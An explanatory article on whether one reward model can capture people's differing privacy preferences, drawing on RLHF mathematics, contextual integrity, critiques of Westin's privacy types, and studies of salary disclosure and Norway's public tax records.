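# Can one reward model represent different people's and cultures' privacy preferences?

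## What a privacy reward is, and what "one model" can mean

A privacy reward is a numerical score for how well an AI assistant handles personal information. Developers learn the score from people's judgments about what an assistant should share or withhold, then use it to train the assistant. People disagree in these judgments, both within one town and between countries, so a developer who wants a single score has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Work on the problem draws on machine learning, theories of privacy, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

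Suppose an assistant has access to its user's email, calendar and bank records, and the user asks it to write to a landlord to apply for a flat. The bank records show a salary of £42,000. The assistant could include that figure in the letter, write that the user's income comfortably covers the rent, or leave money out. The landlord may well expect a figure, but the user may have strong feelings about giving one that they haven't mentioned.

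### From pairwise choices to a trained assistant

Most people can compare two letters an assistant might send and say which is better, even though nobody can write a rule in advance for every possible letter. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses that ability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human choices between responses and fit a reward model to those choices, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

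In the landlord case the prompt, x, is the user's request together with whatever the assistant has found in the user's records. Draft A leaves the salary out and draft B states it. An annotator (usually a paid rater) reads both and picks one. Developers gather many such choices, over many prompts and from many annotators. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and response. The number has no unit of its own. It gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula linking scores to choices:

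P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give draft A a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen draft leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

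A probability of 73% in this formula could describe one wavering person who picks draft A about three times in four, or a population in which 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. The gap in scores is 1 in both cases. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this literature, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable and conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. That is often harmless where people mostly agree on what a good answer looks like. It is less obviously harmless for salaries, because a minority that consistently wants the opposite shows up in the pooled data only as a smaller gap in scores.

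Next comes the assistant itself. It writes letters, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards letters that score well. Developers do not let this run without limit. The reward model only approximates the people behind it, and hard optimisation tends to find text that scores well for bad reasons. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

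maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the assistant's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each response y for a prompt x, and π₀ is the policy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The weight β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

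where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Lambert derives it by rewriting the objective as a divergence between π and the right-hand side of this formula, plus a term that does not depend on π. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two arguments match, so the best policy is the right-hand side itself.

Z(x) cancels when we compare two drafts, so the odds of writing A over B equal the starting odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the starting model writes each draft half the time and A's reward is higher by 1. The trained assistant then leaves the salary out of 73% of its letters with β = 1, and 98% with β = 0.25. Real training only approximates this exact solution, but it shifts the odds in the same direction, so a modest preference among annotators can become a near-uniform habit in the assistant. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation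 can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor when the reward was learned.

### When a disclosure is appropriate

This mathematics doesn't specify what annotators should judge. Much of the research on AI assistants and privacy relies on contextual integrity, a theory developed by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed it to address public surveillance, because established theories struggled to explain what is wrong with recording people who are in plain view. She argued that every social context has norms about which information belongs in it and where that information may go. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary. With a landlord, it is usually more appropriate to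 share one's salary than one's medical details.

On this view, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, not secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, uses income as an example: people do not ask coworkers about their salaries, but building owners expect tenants to give details of their finances. Under this theory, a tenant who gives those details to get a flat loses no privacy, because the flow fits the norm.

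A complete statement of a norm specifies five parameters. The table lists them for the letter, and each row includes one change that could make an acceptable disclosure unacceptable.

| Parameter | In the letter to the landlord | A change that could reverse the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | The user's annual salary | The illness behind a gap in employment |
| Subject | The user | The user's sister, who will not live there |
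| Sender | The user, through the assistant | The user's employer, unasked |
| Recipient | The landlord | A future neighbour |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to assess the application | With freedom to sell the figure to advertisers |

The transmission principle, the least familiar of these, is a condition on the flow, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, also count the purpose of the disclosure as part of it. Nissenbaum's five do not separately include how the recipient uses the data, though she writes that she is increasingly persuaded that use should be added. It might belong there because the landlord could use the same figure, sent under the same promise of confidentiality, to check that the tenant can pay or to work out how much rent the tenant would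 tolerate.

Gaps in the description also matter when collecting training data. Nissenbaum cites two large studies that used short scenarios. They found that people attend to all five parameters and that descriptions are ambiguous when some are missing. Two annotators who judge the letter differently may therefore disagree about privacy, or they may be imagining different landlords. A fuller prompt resolves only the second kind of disagreement.

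The theory presumes that existing norms are right, but an evaluator can then test them against the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum accepts the critics' point that some practices may be entrenched because they benefit the powerful. For example, an evaluator might reasonably test the expectation that tenants disclose their finances while landlords disclose nothing comparable. Nissenbaum also says that many of her examples come from contemporary American life, and that norms vary between cultures and over time.

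### Norms, preferences and the two errors

A person's privacy preferences can differ from their group's privacy norms. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), a study of AI-delegated information sharing, defines norms as a society's or community's consensus on whether an information flow is appropriate, and ties preferences to individuals' everyday decisions about what to disclose. Flemings and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that asks for a phone number to complete a booking. Sharing the number is generally acceptable, but a particular user may still refuse.

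Researchers disagree about which of the two an assistant should follow. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that context alone is not enough, since acceptable disclosure may differ between users in the same context. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that preferences collected from users may miss the collective and ethical side of privacy that contextual integrity is meant to protect. Nissenbaum's theory allows a norm to override a person's wishes, as when a doctor reports a patient's communicable disease to public health officials.

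Both camps can be right about different cases. The harm from silence about the disease falls on other people. The salary is the tenant's own information, and withholding it mostly risks weakening their application, so it is hard to see why the norm should prevail in that case.

The vocabulary of RLHF makes this distinction easy to miss, because a "preference" there is just a choice between two responses. An annotator who reads about an invented tenant and picks one of two drafts has judged what suits that tenant, but might choose differently about sharing their own payslip. A reward fitted to such choices probably represents norms more than privacy preferences.

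An assistant can leak information it should have withheld or omit information the task needs. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected privacy judgments from 599 people and had annotators mark both errors. They call a response clean when it contains neither. Both errors need to be measured because an assistant judged only on leaks could score perfectly by sending the landlord an empty letter, while one judged only on omissions could paste in the whole bank statement without penalty.

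Which error a letter contains can depend on the user. If the landlord will not consider applicants without an income figure and the user is happy to give one, draft A has an omission. If the user minds sharing it, and a line saying that the income covers the rent would have been enough, draft B has a leak. A leak is also harder to correct, because the user cannot take back a number the assistant has already sent, while a landlord can write back to ask for a missing one.

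### One score, one network or one of several

Whether one reward model can represent people who disagree about privacy depends on the design, because "one reward model" can refer to quite different ones.

In the ordinary design, a reward model computes one score, r(x, y), for each prompt x and response y, whoever the user is. An aggregated privacy reward is such a model, learned from many people's pooled judgments with no information about who made which. Its scores can still depend on context, which the prompt supplies. It can give a high score to disclosing a salary in a letter to a landlord and a low score to disclosing it in a message to a coworker. It can also reflect different local customs if the prompts mention the place and the annotators know the custom. Such a model can therefore represent much of the variation in norms, but it can't represent the opposite preferences of two tenants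 in the same situation if nothing in the prompt tells them apart.

A user-conditioned reward computes r(x, y, u), where u is information about the user, such as past decisions or a short description of what the person is comfortable sharing. The model is still one network with one set of weights, but it can score draft A above draft B for one tenant and below it for another. Fitting a separate model to every user would take far more data than most users supply. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that avoid this by placing all users in a shared low-dimensional space and estimating each person's position from a few choices.

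These two designs differ less than the notation suggests, since a developer could put u in the prompt. The training data matters more. If the records of annotators' choices include no information about the annotators, the network has little from which to learn how preferences vary with u.

In the third design, a pluralistic reward method, "one reward model" is one member of a set, r₁, r₂ and so on, that developers maintain together. Developers usually build the set by grouping annotators, by demographics or by patterns in their choices, and fitting a reward to each group. Each reward can then treat salaries consistently without having to fit the other groups' preferences. This adds a step, because something has to determine which reward applies to this particular letter.

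Critics worry that single rewards erase minorities. Tamber and colleagues write of their own work that privacy norms may be plural as well as noisy, and that one aggregate reward can smooth over legitimate disagreement. This objection applies directly only to the ordinary design, r(x, y), which gives one score for everyone. A user-conditioned reward can represent the reluctant tenant's preferences, but not if u reveals too little or if too few similar people took part in training. A set of rewards can misrepresent the same tenant if no reward in the set matches that view or if the selection step picks the wrong one. Developers can work on those failures by asking the user or recruiting different annotators, whereas collecting more judgments of the same sort for r(x, y) only makes the average more precise.

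## Westin's three privacy types and the evidence against them

A user-conditioned reward needs some information about each user, and a short questionnaire would be a quick way to get it. The best-known candidate is the Westin index, which uses three questions to sort people into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and unconcerned. A developer could ask the tenant these questions at sign-up and give the resulting type to the reward model as u, but the evidence suggests that the type would be a poor guide to whether to tell the landlord the salary. Some of the reasons also apply to other ways of asking people about privacy.

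### Three statements and eight patterns of answers

The American privacy scholar Alan Westin conducted more than thirty privacy surveys between 1978 and 2004. *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000* (Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues, 2014) describes their history, drawing on a 2005 review by Kumaraguru and Cranor. Westin kept refining the questions and the definitions of the groups. In 1995 he introduced the three-question index that researchers now use to define the three groups, and he used it for nearly a decade to compare results across years. The groups are older than the index, and *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein) traces them to a Westin publication of 1991.

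Respondents rate three statements on a four-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In close paraphrase, the statements are:

- Consumers have lost all control over how companies collect and use personal information.
- Most businesses handle the personal information they collect properly and confidentially.
- Existing laws and organisational practices protect consumer privacy reasonably well today.

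Agreeing that consumers have lost control counts as a privacy-concerned answer. So does disagreeing with the statement about businesses or the one about laws. A person who gives three concerned answers is a fundamentalist, a person who gives none is unconcerned, and everyone else is a pragmatist. The rule uses only whether a person agrees or disagrees with each statement, so there are eight possible patterns of answers.

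| Consumers have lost control | Businesses behave well | Laws protect reasonably | Concerned answers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Disagree | Disagree | 3 | Fundamentalist |
| Agree | Disagree | Agree | 2 | Pragmatist |
| Agree | Agree | Disagree | 2 | Pragmatist |
| Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | 2 | Pragmatist |
| Agree | Agree | Agree | 1 | Pragmatist |
| Disagree | Disagree | Agree | 1 | Pragmatist |
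| Disagree | Agree | Disagree | 1 | Pragmatist |
| Disagree | Agree | Agree | 0 | Unconcerned |

"Pragmatist" is therefore a residual class. If people answered each statement by tossing a coin, 75% of them would count as pragmatists. The class includes both people who agree with all three statements and people who disagree with all three.

The rule also discards how strongly people feel. When Woodruff and colleagues ran the index in 2014, the most common answer to each statement was the milder of the two that showed concern about privacy ("somewhat agree" or "somewhat disagree", depending on the statement). The rule classifies anyone who gives all three of these answers as a fundamentalist, a group that the polling firm Harris Interactive placed at the "maximum extreme of privacy concern" in 2002.

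Harris described pragmatists as people who decide whether to share information by weighing the pros and cons, the protections in place, and their trust in the organisation. The three statements don't test this description, though it may fit many people. They measure beliefs about companies and the law, not what respondents would share, with whom, or in return for what. A tenant who thinks companies are out of control could still be happy to send a landlord a payslip.

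### How the shares move

The sizes of the groups vary a lot between surveys. Woodruff and colleagues compare their three samples from 2014 with two of Westin's. One of their samples came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The other two came from Google Consumer Surveys, where people answer a few questions to access paid web content.

| Survey | Fundamentalist | Pragmatist | Unconcerned |
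|---|---|---|---|
| Westin and Harris, 2001 | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Westin and Harris, 2003 | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Google Consumer Surveys, January 2014 | 38% | 57% | 6% |
| Google Consumer Surveys, February 2014 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Mechanical Turk, 2014 | 49% | 40% | 10% |

The surveys recruited people in different ways, so the table doesn't show whether Americans became more worried. Woodruff and colleagues could make a better comparison because they happened to have run a pilot in April 2013, two months before Edward Snowden revealed surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Between the pilot and the main survey, concern about lost control and about the law rose by roughly 0.08 points on the four-point scale. The sizes of the three types did not change significantly, because the shift was from "somewhat" to "strongly".

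Wording had a much larger effect. In the February survey, 6,000 people each answered either the original questions or one of five versions that replaced "companies" and "businesses" with Amazon, PayPal, Safeway, Visa or Walmart. The original produced 37% fundamentalists and 5% unconcerned, compared with 18% and 25% for the Amazon version and 34% and 16% for the Walmart version. Trust in the company had the largest effect on people's answers, but did not fully account for the differences between companies.

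Naming the company specifies what contextual integrity calls the recipient. The original questions don't specify a recipient, so two people with the same views could fall into different types because one pictured a favourite shop and the other a data broker.

### What pragmatists know

The pragmatist category has mattered well beyond survey research. Under the "notice and choice" approach to privacy in the United States, companies publish privacy policies, and consumers protect themselves by reading the policies and choosing services that suit them. This approach is more reasonable if, as Westin concluded, most consumers weigh such trade-offs carefully.

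Hoofnagle and Urban (2014), in *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus*, tested that conclusion with four years of nationwide telephone surveys of American internet and mobile phone users. Respondents appeared to have gaps in their knowledge of business practices and legal privacy protections. When the surveys directly presented the exchange that online and mobile services offer, including the privacy they would give up, the people whom the index classes as pragmatists acted differently from Westin's model. Hoofnagle and Urban conclude that the typical pragmatist makes choices with a poor understanding of what businesses do and should not be called pragmatic.

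The knowledge gap also weakens the index as a measure of preferences. A respondent who wrongly believes that the law forbids shops from selling their purchase history has good reason to agree that existing laws protect consumers, and that answer alone rules out the fundamentalist type. Learning the actual law might change their type to fundamentalist without changing what they want to keep private. A reward model that used the type as u would partly be learning how much each user knows about privacy law.

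Hoofnagle and Urban's evidence undermines the description of the pragmatist more than the idea that people differ, because badly informed people can still have firm and opposing preferences. But it also makes a single recorded choice harder to interpret. If the tenant approves a letter that includes their salary, believing that the landlord has to delete the figure afterwards, an assistant shouldn't conclude that the tenant is comfortable sharing their salary in general.

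### Twenty scenarios and 74 consequences

By 2014, Westin's types already had a poor record of predicting what people accept. Good predictions could have made the types useful even if they were badly described. Woodruff and colleagues cite earlier work in which the types failed to predict which personal details people disclosed online, or how they responded to location requests from people they knew. A study of hypothetical online purchases found inconsistent correlations with the types.

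Their own study covered a much wider range of situations and also tested whether the types predict decisions better when people know what a disclosure will lead to. Perhaps the types fail to predict decisions because people don't foresee these consequences. For instance, a fundamentalist and an unconcerned person might both post a photo but react very differently if it spread across the internet.

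The researchers gave 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk a questionnaire with the Westin index, other privacy scales and personality tests. They dropped 27 people for careless answers and invited the rest to take a second questionnaire a week later, so that the first would influence it less. The analysis covers the 884 people who completed both.

In the second part, each participant imagined three situations, drawn at random from 20, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to go along with each. In one, a marketing company offers $1,000 and free genetic testing for the rights to all of the participant's medical records. In another, a friend asks to post a video of the participant doing a funny dance. In the one closest to the landlord's letter, a website gives free investment advice but requires details of income, credit history and investments.

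Participants then rated the same decision again, assuming that only one particular outcome would occur. For the investment site, the outcomes ranged from credit card fraud in the participant's name to making enough money to retire. Each situation had three to five outcomes, for a total of 74.

After correction for the number of tests, the three types did not differ significantly in any of the 20 scenarios. A person's type accounted for 0% to 7% of the variance in answers, with an average of 2%. With three groups and about 128 people per scenario, assigning types at random would account for about 1.6% on average. Even if the full 2% were a real effect, knowing someone's type would reduce the typical error in predicting their answer by only about 1%. Fundamentalists made up 55% of the people at one end of the five-point scale and 51% at the other.

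None of the 74 outcomes produced a significant difference between the types after correction. The types were also no more predictive in the scenarios about consumer privacy, which is the subject of the three statements.

This test had some weaknesses that could have hidden a real association. Only about one participant in ten was unconcerned, which leaves around 14 such people in a typical scenario, and correcting for many tests makes each one less likely to detect a real difference. Before the correction, four scenarios, including the investment site, showed a difference at the 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. So there may be a small real association, and Woodruff and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled one out. The situations were also hypothetical and the participants were all American. Still, the order of the three types' averages kept changing from scenario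 to scenario, and an association this hard to detect would be little help with one tenant's letter.

To test whether better scoring would help, the researchers had a clustering algorithm form three groups from the raw answers, including how strongly people agreed or disagreed. It split Westin's fundamentalists, putting 329 in the most concerned group and 146 in the moderate one. The new groups predicted people's choices about as badly as the old ones, with a significant difference in one scenario and one outcome. The more modern privacy scales in the first questionnaire also had only small effects, which did not look robust. Two of those scales contain more specific questions than Westin's, so the problem probably isn't just that his questions are old or crude.

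People's views of the particular situation did predict their answers. Each extra point of perceived risk went with a 0.33-point drop in the likelihood of disclosing, and people who expected a personal advantage were more likely to disclose. The measured variables explained 38% of the variance, and other differences between participants and between scenarios explained another 21%. The comparison with Westin's types isn't entirely fair, because asking how risky a disclosure feels is close to asking whether someone would make it. But the results suggest that a developer would learn more from one question about a specific disclosure, such as telling a landlord your salary, than from three about companies in general.

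### The same two gift cards

Acquisti and colleagues found that people's choices about privacy can depend heavily on how the options are presented, so observing those choices may not get around the limits of questionnaires.

Their research assistants recruited 349 women at a Pittsburgh shopping mall, offering each a gift card for completing a short survey about spending. The researchers were actually studying which card each shopper chose. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to whatever she bought with it. Some shoppers received one of the cards first and could then swap it, while others chose between the two.

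| How the assistants presented the choice | Share ending up with the $10 anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Shopper holds the anonymous card and may swap | 52.1% |
| Open choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Open choice, identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Shopper holds the identified card and may swap | 9.7% |

All of these shoppers faced the same trade of $2 against the privacy of their purchases. About half of those who already had privacy refused to sell it for $2, but fewer than one in ten of those without it would pay $2 to get it. In a separate control group, where the anonymous card was also the more valuable one, 95.7% chose it, which suggests that the shoppers understood the offer.

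If the groups were comparable and holding a card made nobody less attached to it, about 10% of shoppers would keep their purchases private whichever card they started with, and about 48% would take the extra $2 either way. The remaining 42% would keep the card they started with. This is consistent with stable differences between some people, but a large group's apparent preference depends on the default.

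People demand more to give up something than they would pay to acquire it. Acquisti and colleagues estimate that the ratio of these two values is about 5.5 for privacy, compared with an average of 2.9 in studies of ordinary goods. Their estimate depends on the strong simplifying assumption that each shopper valued privacy at either $0 or $2. The evidence that the order in which the cards were described mattered is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the card shoppers started with. The difference between the two orders was only marginally significant, and the researchers tested them on different weekends.

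In a second experiment, 240 people in hospital cafeterias made hypothetical choices between similar cards. Sixty percent said they would keep a $10 untrackable card when offered a $12 trackable one, while 33% said they would give up a $12 trackable card for a $10 untrackable one. Raising the difference in value from $2 to $4 had no detectable effect on their choices.

Answers to follow-up questions, which varied the amounts, explain why. Many people valued the protection at less than 25 cents and many others at more than $11, with relatively few in between. This pattern appeared in every version of the experiment except one, where most answers were at the low end. Westin's surveys usually put most people in the middle group, but the index doesn't measure how much people value a particular disclosure, as this experiment did for one kind of data.

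An assistant that drafts letters also sets a starting point. More tenants may leave their salary in a draft that includes it, with an offer to remove it, than would add it to a draft that doesn't. The size of that effect is a guess, because these experiments didn't involve sharing salaries. Developers who collect annotators' choices between two drafts could at least vary which draft comes first, and record which version a user saw before approving a letter.

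### The case for segments

Researchers have kept building privacy types, usually from richer information than Westin's. Dupree, Devries and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Personas*, clustered users by their attitudes and behaviour towards security practices. Hrynenko and Cavallaro (2025), in *Identifying Privacy Personas*, also consider what people know, how important they think privacy is, and how confident they are that they can protect themselves (self-efficacy). They read free-text answers to find recurring traits and group respondents by how similar their answers are.

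The best argument for such types is that they help in choosing suitable explanations and privacy tools for different people, which is what Hrynenko and Cavallaro want to do. Two tenants may be equally keen to hide their salaries, but one of them might not know that the assistant can read the bank records. A persona based on knowledge could show that they need different help, even if it didn't predict what either would share.

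Westin's pragmatist is still used this way. The University of Michigan's *The Privacy Pragmatist*, a web page for people whose habits match the type, flatteringly describes them as balanced, cautious and practical, then warns that they can underestimate how far others might misuse their data. That warning is fairly close to Hoofnagle and Urban's criticism.

The original index probably does measure a real attitude. People's answers to its three questions are related. The Mechanical Turk sample had 49% fundamentalists, so if the answers were unrelated, at most about 1% of the sample could have been unconcerned, but around 10% were. Fundamentalists also differed modestly from the other types on six personality measures, including the weight they give to purity and authority in moral questions. Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the index may reflect a deep-seated view of privacy that the pros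 and cons of a particular disclosure don't fully capture.

A type that barely improves prediction is also a weak first guess about a new user. It could mislead a developer who takes the label literally and withholds useful information from every "fundamentalist". Woodruff and colleagues suspect that any small set of types will be limited in how well it predicts particular decisions, because it has to ignore details those decisions depend on. Developers could instead group people by their choices between actual disclosures and learn a separate reward for each group, which would at least start from the right kind of data.

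### Choosing what to tell the reward model

Suppose a developer trains a user-conditioned reward, r(x, y, u), on the preferences of 100 tenants, with the Westin type as u. Fifty tenants always want the salary left out of the letter, and 50 always want it included. If each type contains equal numbers of both, the Bradley–Terry model fits a probability of 50% within every type, so the two drafts get equal scores whatever u is. The reward model is conditioned on the user but behaves just like an aggregated one. A developer who looked only at the effect of u might conclude that personalisation is pointless, even though every tenant has a firm preference.

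If u instead recorded whether each tenant had been willing to tell a previous landlord their income, and most tenants were consistent, the same training method would learn a large gap in scores for each group, in opposite directions. The user could supply this information in a few sentences, or the assistant could take it from past decisions. Either way, the record should include who was going to receive the information, what the user thought the recipient would do with it, and whether the income figure was already in the draft.

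## Salaries and tax returns: disclosing income in different countries

The 100 tenants in that example and their even split are invented. To judge how much a single reward would lose, a developer needs to know how real people divide over disclosing their income, how strongly they feel, and whether they differ more from people in their own country or from people abroad. Two economists have measured the division and the strength of feeling inside one company, with money at stake. Evidence about countries comes from Norway, where tax records are public, and from a survey that offered people in six countries hypothetical payments for their bank data.

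### An email to five colleagues

In *The Salary Taboo*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2023) studied 755 employees of a large commercial bank in Southeast Asia. The bank keeps salaries confidential and normally discourages staff from sharing them, but it endorsed the experiment and helped fund the research. Cullen worked at the bank at the time.

Participants read about an email that the researchers could send to five named colleagues with the same job title in the same unit. The email would give the participant's name and salary and say it was part of an experiment. Participants first said whether they wanted the researchers to send it. Those who did then stated the most they would pay for it, and those who didn't stated the least they would accept to allow it. Both amounts could go up to $125, about four days' pay, and anyone who named $125 was certain to get the outcome they had chosen.

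To encourage honest answers, the researchers used a standard method, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. Suppose an employee would let the email go out for $60 or more. She names an amount, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is higher than her amount, she receives that price and her colleagues receive the email. If it is lower, she gets nothing and her salary stays private. Her best answer is $60, because asking for $90 could make her miss a price of $75, and asking for $40 could make her reveal her salary for only $50. The researchers carried out the result for only about 1% of the people they invited, but nobody knew in advance who these would be.

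Eighty percent of employees preferred to conceal their salary, while 20% preferred to have the email sent. About 40% of all participants had weak preferences, worth less than $5 in either direction. Another 40% refused to reveal their salary even for $125. The remaining fifth either wanted between $5 and $125 to reveal it or would pay more than $5 to reveal it.

Cullen and Perez-Truglia suggest that people would pay for an email they could write themselves because the experiment gave them an excuse to reveal their salaries without seeming to gloat, and perhaps without having to hear their colleagues' in return.

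These people had the same employer and considered the same kind of disclosure to the same kind of recipient, but they wanted opposite things. An aggregated privacy reward trained on their yes-or-no answers would score concealing above revealing for everyone. It would also treat someone who would reveal a salary for $2 the same as someone who refuses $125, because a yes-or-no answer shows only which option a person prefers, not how strongly.

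### How much of the reluctance is about salary

Some people might dislike any email about themselves. To check this, the researchers gave a random half of the participants a version of the survey that replaced salary with seniority (years at the bank).

| Response | Salary | Seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Finds it unacceptable to ask someone about it | 69% | 7% |
| Would feel at least a little uncomfortable asking colleagues | 89% | 23% |
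| Refuses $125 to reveal their own | 40% | 23% |

When the question is about seniority instead of salary, the norm against asking almost disappears, but refusals to tell fall only by about half. The remaining refusals may reflect career tactics, a dislike of having researchers email one's colleagues, or confusion about the bidding. Because people were randomly assigned to the two surveys, the gap of 17 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of how many more people refuse when the question is about salary. Treating the whole 40% who refused to reveal their salary as people with a strong taboo about pay would probably overstate how common that taboo is.

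The dollar amounts probably make the employees who wanted to reveal their salary look less determined than those who wanted to conceal it. Cullen and Perez-Truglia describe the concealers' amounts as willingness to pay for privacy, but these employees already had privacy and stated what they would accept to lose it. The employees who wanted to reveal their salary stated what they would pay to do so. The gift card experiment suggested that people ask for several times more to give up privacy than they would pay to get it. The 80–20 split doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the question before the bidding.

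### Circumstances behind a preference

Part of the disagreement may come from what people earn. Employees who believed they earned more than their colleagues were more reluctant to reveal their salary. They valued privacy about $30 more for each standard deviation increase in perceived relative pay. This estimate has a standard error of $17, so the real effect could be small. Seniority showed no such pattern.

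Cullen and Perez-Truglia think high earners are reluctant to disclose their salaries because they worry about resentment and about their position in later pay negotiations. A theory based on status would predict the opposite, since disclosing a high salary is a way to show it off.

If that is right, a reward model could represent some of the disagreement without any information about users' attitudes. An assistant's prompt might show that the user earns more than the colleagues in the conversation, and an ordinary reward model, r(x, y), could learn that people in this position usually want more discretion. But people act on what they believe about their pay, and the bank's employees knew little about their colleagues' salaries. Their guesses of the average for the five colleagues were off by 14.6%, hardly better than the 16% error from assuming that everyone earned the same as they did. An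 assistant with accurate salary records could therefore misjudge how its user feels.

The effect of disclosing a salary could also depend on who receives the information. A high salary strengthens an application for a flat, so an employee who keeps theirs from colleagues might be glad to tell a landlord. A reward model would have to learn how willingness to disclose depends on pay and recipient together, which takes more data than learning that high earners are private.

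Differences between men and women explain little here. Women valued salary privacy at about $17 less than men did, but the standard error was $13, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If a developer split the bank's employees by sex and fitted a reward to each group, both rewards would favour concealment, and neither would represent the people who wanted to send the email.

### Asking as a form of disclosure

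Assistants will also request information on a user's behalf. At the bank, 89% of participants expected that if they asked a colleague about salary, the colleague would ask about theirs. An assistant that asks a coworker the going rate for a job may therefore pressure its user to disclose their own salary, even if its message contains nothing private.

The researchers used a guessing game to measure people's reluctance to ask about salaries. Participants had three minutes to guess the average salary of the five colleagues and could win between $13 and $65 for coming within 5% of the truth. Only 32% succeeded. The researchers then asked how much better participants would do if they had an extra week and could ask the people on the list. On average, participants expected the week to remove 54% of their remaining doubt about salaries, compared with 75% for seniority. Even with a prize of $65,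 a quarter were unwilling to search for salary information.

People who don't ask coworkers about pay negotiate with less information, so an assistant that never raises the subject could leave out something its user needs. But the coworker being asked also has privacy preferences, and the user can't speak for that coworker.

### Norway's searchable incomes

Norwegian tax records have been public since the nineteenth century. Until 2001, anyone who wanted to see another person's income had to make a formal request in person at a tax office. That autumn, Norwegian media digitised the records and set up websites where people could find anyone's income in seconds. By 2007, 40% of Norwegian adults reported having used these websites.

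Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to estimate how this affected people. The study looked at how the gap in well-being between richer and poorer people changed after 2001, because a change in average happiness would also reflect everything else that changed in Norway. The happiness gap grew by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%.

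Several findings suggest that the websites caused this. Perez-Truglia found that the happiness gap had been stable before 2001, rose that year and stayed at the higher level for the next 12 years. The gap did not change among people who were unlikely to have internet access. Similar surveys in Germany, which had no comparable change in transparency, also showed no change in the gap.

The happiness gap can widen because poorer people become less happy, richer people become happier, or both. The websites also let people see how their incomes compared with others' and let others see their incomes. Perez-Truglia expects both to matter. People may lose self-esteem when they learn that they are poorer than they thought, and feel ashamed when acquaintances find out. Of these two harms, an assistant that passed on its user's income could cause only the shame.

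Supporters of the records hoped that publicity would deter corrupt politicians and tax evaders. But most visitors looked up friends, relatives and other people they knew, a practice the Norwegian media called "tax porn". One smartphone app used the records to rank a user's Facebook friends by income, and another tool mapped neighbours' incomes.

In 2014 the government let people see who had looked at their records, and the number of searches fell by 88%. The number of people logging in didn't fall much, but most of them now came to find out who had searched for them. Reck, Slemrod and Vattø, in *Public disclosure of tax information* (2022), analysed about a million searches from 2014 and 2015. Around a quarter were within households or workplaces that the researchers could identify, and the main motive appeared to be social comparison. Some people evidently kept looking up relatives and coworkers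 even though the other person could find out.

In terms of contextual integrity, the 2014 rule changed the transmission principle, because people were now notified when someone searched for their income. The data, its subjects and its possible recipients stayed the same. The drop in searches suggests that people would not have made most of the earlier ones openly. Training prompts that described Norwegian incomes only as public would omit the notification, which made so much difference to people's behaviour.

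### Law, custom and personal wishes

Although a public register reflects a country's law, it is weak evidence that people are comfortable being in it, because they never had a choice. In the decade after 2001, Norwegians argued about whether the records should be easy to search online, without politicians or the public reaching a consensus. Sweden, Finland and Iceland, which also make tax records public by law, had similar debates. Perez-Truglia cites survey data in which poorer households were more likely than richer ones to oppose Norway's policy. An assistant that assumed every Norwegian was comfortable disclosing income would therefore tend to serve poorer users worse.

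The law can also be more permissive than custom. Between 2016 and 2018, 13 American states passed laws that punish employers for retaliating against workers who discuss their pay. Cullen and Perez-Truglia expect such laws to have a limited effect at first, because many workers would still be reluctant to ask. Their experiment supports this, since most employees still preferred secrecy even though the bank lifted its own rule during the study. In a 2017 survey they cite, 70% of Americans aged 18 to 36 said they never discussed salaries with coworkers. Yet the names and salaries of American state employees are available online. A nurse at a state hospital could therefore have much less privacy than one at a private hospital nearby, even if both were brought up with the same manners about money.

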